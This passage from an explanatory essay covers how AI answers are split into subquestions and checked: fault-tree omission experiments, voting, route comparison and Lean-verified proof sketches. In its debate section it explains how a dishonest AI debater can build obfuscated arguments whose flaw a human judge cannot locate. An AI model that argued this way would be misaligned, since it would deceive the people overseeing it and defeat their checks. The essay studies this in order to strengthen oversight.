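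Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as everybody else, which seems slightly too harsh. The mechanics made about 41% of the necessary adjustment, while students with the same tree made 16%. Both groups of mechanics were small, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but a later experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) had a similar result. People who knew more about the subject also adjusted too little, but they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less.

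Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether participants were reasonably assuming that an expert's list would include the main causes. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was and found that credibility explained none of the effect. The effect arose mainly because people don't easily think of causes that aren't shown. Unclear categories added to the problem. In the car tree, for example, cold weather appears under both the battery and the engine, so a person who thinks of it may not know where to count it.

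Asking reviewers to list whatever is missing can backfire. In the study from 2000, people who had to come up with more causes gave a smaller share to other problems than people who had to come up with fewer. Finding many causes felt difficult, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few remained. People with little knowledge relied on this feeling, while people with more knowledge relied on the causes they had thought of. A reviewer who knows little about household budgets might therefore search hard for a missing expense, find none, and become more confident that the list is complete.

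The fault-tree experiments only approximate the task of overseeing a split. Participants estimated percentages, and in the original task nobody asked them to look for omissions. Someone given the shortened tree might well have named the ignition system if asked what else could go wrong. But the omitted branches were ordinary parts of a familiar machine, and participants had been warned that the list was incomplete. An overseer checking an AI's split of an unfamiliar problem will usually have less information to work with.

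### A flaw that nobody can locate

The opposite case is a complete list that contains a false answer nobody can find. This happens in debate, a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. In the recursive version, one debater splits its answer into subclaims and the opponent disputes one of them. They repeat this with the disputed subclaim until they reach one simple enough for the person to judge. The person sees only one path through the tree of subclaims, so the method depends on the opponent being able to identify the false one.

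*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments with human debaters in which this assumption failed. It illustrates the problem using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes that nobody has found. An honest debater can show that the number has prime factors with a test that detects such products without finding the factors. A dishonest debater denies this, picks some number X, and makes two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it.

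If both claims were true, the number would have no prime factors, so the split is sound. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding the factors. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges. Suppose this produces 1,024 ranges and exactly one contains a factor. An honest debater who has to guess at every level will reach that range in one of every 1,024 debates, on average. In the others, the judge checks a range, finds no factor, and has no reason to reject the dishonest argument.

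Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the two arguments look so different. But for all the physics questions they were studying, such as one about an iceberg and one about a train on a circular track, they could build dishonest arguments that were hard to distinguish from honest ones. To do this, the debater repeatedly asserts subclaims that are each probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, about five of ten such subclaims will be false, and together they can support almost anything. The debater doesn't know which ones are false, so questioning the debater won't reveal them.

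They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It is hard because an honest argument can look the same. Its opponent can claim that there is probably an error somewhere without being able to say where, and the judge again sees many steps that all appear correct. The honest trees were also long, and two of them had around 30 parts with less than half of the tree written out. Small doubts about each step compound over a long argument, so a judge would need to be more certain of each step than people usually can be.

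The debate experiments also ran into the fault that had misled Ought's judges, in which every claim is true but together the claims suggest something false. Barnes and Christiano dealt with it by adding a question to each round about which answer the subanswers best support, so that an honest debater can attack the inference itself. They had no similar fix for obfuscated arguments, and concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when it contains many flaws.

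*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason to expect the problem to persist with capable AI. A system may reach its answer by a short calculation that people can't follow, while the version people can check is too long for the system to write out. Debate explores only part of that long version, and the short calculation may not show which part is wrong.

Prover–estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, removes the need to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. An estimator that knows only that something is wrong somewhere can lower every probability a little. If 1,000 subclaims must all be true and each gets 99.9%, the whole claim gets about 37%. The prover gains nothing by disputing these probabilities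 unless it can tell which subclaims are false.

The same move works against an honest prover whose argument depends on 1,000 steps all being right. So the guarantee that an honest side can win without far more computation than its opponent requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Some true claims may have no such argument. Researchers disagreed about how much this result matters. One praised the proof but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten decomposition. Another thought it should, because the problem would now mainly stop some true claims from winning instead of letting false ones win. Both wanted more experiments, and the second thought the practical value of debate depends on how expensive it is to train models this way.

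## Which repairs reach which kind of error?

People tend to overlook what a split leaves out, so it matters whether another repair would catch the omission. Many common repairs can't, because they improve the answers without changing the questions. For example, if the splitter forgot insurance, asking five workers about the rent gives a more reliable rent figure but still no figure for insurance.

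| Repair | Leaf errors | Split errors |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on each subquestion | Yes, if they are rare and independent | No |
| Discarding suspicious answers | Some | No |
| A stronger answerer | Yes | No, though it may cope with a badly shaped question |
| Reviewing the split before any work | No | Yes, unless the reviewer has the same blind spot |
| Choosing each subquestion after the last answer | Some, by asking again | Those that an answer exposes |
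| Comparing with a direct answer | Those the two routes don't share | Those the two routes don't share |
| Proof by computer-checked lemmas | Yes | Missing cases and wrong rules, but not false or useless lemmas |

### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a system called MAKER used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would make about a thousand mistakes, and one is enough to spoil the solution.

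As in Pushkin and Abbé's experiments, a separate call to the model, here OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini, makes each move and writes down the new position. The system repeats the call until one reply is three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each reply is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong replies agree. The right reply then wins by k votes with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

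If each reply is right 99.9% of the time, a lead of three votes gives a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. If each reply is right 99% of the time, that chance falls to 34%, but a lead of four votes raises it to 99%. The lead needed grows very slowly with the length of the task, which is why voting can work over a million steps.

MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand shorter ones. In one long reply, the model overlooked that the smallest disk was on top of the second smallest. It found three legal moves where the instructions said there would be one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. Such replies were too few to affect the average accuracy much. Discarding them helped mainly by reducing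 the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, where voting is most likely to fail.

The system made every move correctly. The hardest step needed 18 votes because many replies read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. They took disk 14, which was at the bottom, to be on top and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies recorded the new position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes between two candidates.

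The result concerns leaf errors only, because every call also received a known procedure for the puzzle. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the procedure moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the procedure to separate carrying out a strategy from finding one, and they leave finding strategies to future work.

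The procedure works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, it would move the tower to the middle peg instead of the third. All two million moves would be legal and follow the instructions, and the calls would vote for them by the usual large margins, so adding votes would only make the wrong result more certain.

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the system multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers, and let it vote on the splits as well. Several calls each proposed a way to divide the problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the results, and other calls voted for the best proposal. The system voted on the answers in the same way. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Such voting can remove an occasional bad split, but if most of the proposals leave out the insurance, the winning one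 will too. Multiplication is also a favourable case, since there are standard ways to divide it.

Like voting, a stronger answerer can raise accuracy only as far as the quality of the split allows. Liu and colleagues tried three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, as splitter and as answerer on competition mathematics. Enlarging the answerer raised accuracy much more than enlarging the splitter, the opposite of what Cai and colleagues found in their search system. For such problems, it is therefore better to strengthen the answerer than the splitter.

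### Reviewing the split before any work

Under the definition of a sound split, a reviewer can check a split without answering any of the subquestions. The reviewer assumes that every subquestion has a true answer and asks whether those answers would settle the original question. One way to do this is to look for two cases that have the same answers to every subquestion but different answers to the original question, such as an insured and an uninsured household with otherwise equal costs. Such a pair shows that no rule for combining the answers can work.

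*Hi-Q* (2026) describes a question-answering system with a check of this type. The system splits a question into two parts and gives a language model the original question and both parts. The model judges whether the parts together are equivalent to the original and keep all its conditions. If not, it writes a corrected split. A check like this should catch the mistake about the Earl of Eglinton before any search, because the two subquestions together ask about his mother's family.

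One review at the root can save half the tree, so the check is efficient. How much it catches depends on what the reviewer compares the split with. *Hi-Q*'s model compares the split with the wording of the question, so it would miss the forgotten insurance, as would Li and colleagues' test for completeness. The search for two households that differ only in their insurance could expose the omission, but only if the reviewer thinks of insurance. If the reviewer is a copy of the splitter, it will often overlook the same things.

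A decomposition can miss even the parts that a claim states. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) tests a system that checks claims by turning each one into as many detailed questions as possible. For example, the claim that San Jose is the biggest city in Texas becomes a question about whether San Jose is in Texas and another about whether it is the biggest city there. A language model compared the questions with an existing list of each claim's parts and found that they covered about 89% of the parts, whichever model had written them. A reviewer of a new problem has no such list and has to work out the parts.

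### Choosing the next question after seeing the last answer

A splitter that writes one subquestion at a time can change course when an answer looks wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this approach alongside the chain and branching plans described earlier, which fix every subtask at the start, and averaged the scores over five runs.

| Task | One subtask at a time | Chain fixed at the start | Branching plan fixed at the start |
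|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.6 | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 44.7 | 52.1 | 48.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 89.9 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| Story around 5 trivia answers | 61.5 | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| Story around 10 trivia answers | 62.7 | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| HotpotQA | 53.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Average | 67.3 | 67.8 | 69.4 |

Working one subtask at a time was clearly best only for programming, where it beat the fixed plans by 6 to 7 points. On HotpotQA it scored about 10 points below both. Liu and colleagues suggest that programming suits this approach because programmers improve code by revising it repeatedly.

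None of the tested methods used outside tools, which probably explains much of the weak result. When a model answers from the text it started with, its earlier answers seldom contain anything it couldn't have used in its plan. Search results and web pages contain new information, and the web agents described earlier succeeded more often when they could replan after a failure, though replanning also gave them a second attempt. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about search systems.

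An answer can prompt a correction only if it looks wrong to the splitter. The small splitter in the earl's case received the name Anne Livingstone and continued without making a correction. Similarly, no figure for rent, food or transport would reveal that insurance is missing.

### Comparing two routes to the answer

A check on the final result can respond to either kind of error, because it doesn't require knowing where the error arose. Liu and colleagues tested a version in which a model rates its confidence in the finished answer, and a low rating makes the system start again with a different method. Without this check, the score on the programming tasks fell from 88.6 to 86.0.

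Another version answers the question twice, once directly and once through subquestions, and treats a disagreement as a warning. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine models, which had to answer 1,433 questions from memory, each needing several facts. If the two answers differed in meaning, the system replied that it didn't know.

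The table shows how many of GPT-5.1's wrong direct answers this caught on four of the six question sets. The second column gives the result of a simpler method, which is to ask the direct question seven times and flag the answer unless at least four replies agree.

| Question set | Wrong answers caught by repeated asking | Wrong answers caught by comparing routes | Flags from comparing routes that were right |
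|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 18% | 63% | 86% |
| FRAMES | 12% | 52% | 66% |
| Mintaka | 15% | 32% | 68% |
| MuSiQue | 5% | 59% | 75% |

Repeated asking caught so little because a model often gives the same wrong answer every time, which is also the main weakness of voting. A second route makes the model recall different facts, so it is less likely to repeat the mistake. The gap between the two methods depends partly on how many matching replies are required. When Madhwal and colleagues required six or seven instead of four, repeated asking became much more competitive, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it did slightly better than comparing routes.

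The comparison can't catch an error that both routes share. GPT-5.1 got 35% of the CRAG question set wrong, and the two routes disagreed on only 40% of those questions. On the rest, the model gave the same wrong answer both ways. Asking the model whether it was sure worked better on this set, and combining the two checks worked best.

A disagreement also doesn't show which answer to trust. When the frontier models' two routes disagreed, both answers were wrong about 67% of the time, and each route was right in about half of the remaining cases. A system can therefore use the method to decide when to stop, but doing so takes 5.6 times as many tokens as a single direct answer.

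These figures measure how well the comparison finds answering errors. Madhwal and colleagues checked every split by hand to rule out bad ones, so any disagreement had to come from the answers. The comparison should expose bad splits too, since the direct answer doesn't use the split, but they didn't test this. When they had Qwen2.5-72B write the splits, 103 of the 120 they inspected were valid. With the other 17, a disagreement could come from either source.

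The two routes should therefore share as little as possible. In the household example, a person who estimates the year's spending from memory may forget the insurance, just as the splitter did. The total that left the bank account that year is a better comparison because it includes the insurance whether or not anyone remembers it.

### Splits that a computer checks

In formal proof, a computer can check the split itself. People or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in a precise language, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step. To split a theorem, the writer states some lemmas (smaller statements that help prove it), puts the word "sorry" in place of each lemma's proof, and then proves the theorem from the lemmas. If Lean accepts that proof, the lemmas imply the theorem. The writer can run this check before proving any of the lemmas.

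The earlier example about |x| ≥ x shows how this works. Here is the faulty split, with one lemma for positive numbers and one for negative numbers:

```
lemma positive_case (x : ℝ) (h : 0 < x) : x ≤ |x| := by sorry
lemma negative_case (x : ℝ) (h : x < 0) : x ≤ |x| := by sorry

theorem main_claim (x : ℝ) : x ≤ |x| := by
  rcases lt_trichotomy x 0 with h | h | h
  · exact negative_case x h
  · done   -- x = 0: neither lemma applies
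  · exact positive_case x h
```

The `rcases` line splits the theorem into three cases: x < 0, x = 0 and x > 0. Lean accepts the first and third but reports an error at the second, because nothing proves the claim for zero. If the writer changes the first lemma to cover x ≥ 0 and uses it for the middle case as well, Lean accepts the split. The two lemmas are then separate small tasks, and Lean checks their proofs too, so it also rejects a wrong answer to a leaf.

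This rules out a missing case, a wrong combining rule and a combination error, all of which are hard to detect in ordinary questions. Several recent provers (AI systems that write formal proofs) rely on it. *Hilbert* (2025) describes one that writes up to four such sketches for a theorem and turns the gaps in a valid sketch into separate theorems. Before trying to prove these, the prover checks that together they prove the original theorem. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) applies the same procedure recursively, so a lemma that is too hard gets its own sketch. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) uses it to verify computer programs, with four standard ways to split a problem: separating the parts of a compound statement, treating each case separately, breaking an equation into a chain of smaller ones, or proving a first case and then the step from each case to the next.

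### False lemmas

Lean's check doesn't catch every faulty split. Suppose the splitter proposes the lemma that |x| = x for every real number x, and the theorem follows from it immediately. Lean accepts the split, but no worker can prove the lemma because it is false for x = −1.

The system in *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes a plan of lemmas for the whole theorem, sends them to separate workers, and revises the plan when some fail. A worker that suspects its lemma is false can try to disprove it. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American university mathematics competition, workers disproved one to four lemmas in each of 292 problems (43%). This figure is a share of problems, not of lemmas, and it leaves out false lemmas that no worker disproved.

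One false lemma claimed that any function on the whole numbers that never decreases and satisfies f(ab) = f(a)f(b) must be a power, such as n² or n³. A worker disproved it with the function that is always zero, which meets both conditions but isn't a power, because every power equals 1 at n = 1. The worker suggested adding the condition f(1) = 1, and the next version of the plan included it. A disproof like this reveals a split error and often how to fix it, while a wrong total in the household example never reveals either.

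A lemma can also be true but too hard. In another problem, a worker used up its budget on a lemma about polynomials, reported that the statement was probably right, and proposed a separate smaller lemma for each case. The revised plan adopted these lemmas, and workers proved them all on the next attempt, so a better split repaired a failure to answer. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a system that judges whether a lemma is provable before working on it, which should avoid some wasted effort.

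The system solved 200 of the 672 problems with its first plan and had solved 508 after 16 rounds of revision. That gain combines the effects of repairing false lemmas, splitting hard ones more finely, and making extra attempts at proofs, so it doesn't measure any one of them separately.

Nine difficult problems from PutnamBench's 2025 questions and other competitions provide better evidence about splitting. The system failed on all nine in 4 to 12 runs each, but solved every one when it was given an ordinary written proof from a stronger model to base its plan on. Chung and colleagues conclude that working out the plan was the bottleneck. The written proofs probably helped the workers a little too, since a plan based on a good proof has easier lemmas.

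### Lemmas that get nowhere

A split can also be valid but useless if its lemmas don't make the theorem easier to prove. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, built a prover in which Lean checks that the lemmas imply the theorem and a language model then reviews whether they make it easier. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, while the same model writing whole proofs solved none in 128 attempts per problem.

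Kung and colleagues tested the reviewer by removing it and rerunning the system on one of the hardest problems, which the full system had solved within two attempts. Without the reviewer, it failed eight times. In one of those runs, the system rewrote its goal by replacing some terms with their definitions, then proposed a lemma that put the original terms back, which gave word for word the statement it had started from. Lean accepted the split, since a statement implies itself, and the system repeated this until its budget ran out. A single problem is weak evidence for how much a reviewer helps in general, but Lean, by design, can't detect this kind of failure.

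Other developers have seen the same behaviour. The reviewing instructions in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) call for rejecting a sketch if it hides the whole goal inside a single lemma, or if any lemma is false or contributes nothing substantial to the proof. A language model makes these judgements, so they can be wrong in a way that Lean's check can't.

### Statements that don't say what was meant

Lean checks the theorem as written and cannot check whether it matches what the writer meant. One false lemma that Chung and colleagues found was that doubling a number adds a zero to the end of its binary digits. This is true in the usual notation, where 5 is 101 and 10 is 1010, but Lean's library lists binary digits from last to first, so the zero goes at the beginning. A worker disproved the lemma using the number 5, and the next plan corrected it and the lemmas that depended on it.

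That mistake came to light because it made the lemma false. A misstatement that leaves the theorem provable can't be found that way. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. If the writer uses natural numbers, it is therefore easy to prove that a household's income minus its spending is never below zero. The theorem holds even for a household that earned 20,000 and spent 22,000, so it doesn't show whether that household is in debt.

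The statement at the root therefore still depends on somebody's judgement. Kung and colleagues had Lean experts write and check all 60 theorem statements in their benchmark by hand. Whether Lean catches an omission also depends on the definition it is given. Lean will reject any proof of a household's total spending that leaves out insurance if the formal definition of spending includes it, but will accept a total of 20,400 if whoever wrote the definition forgot insurance.
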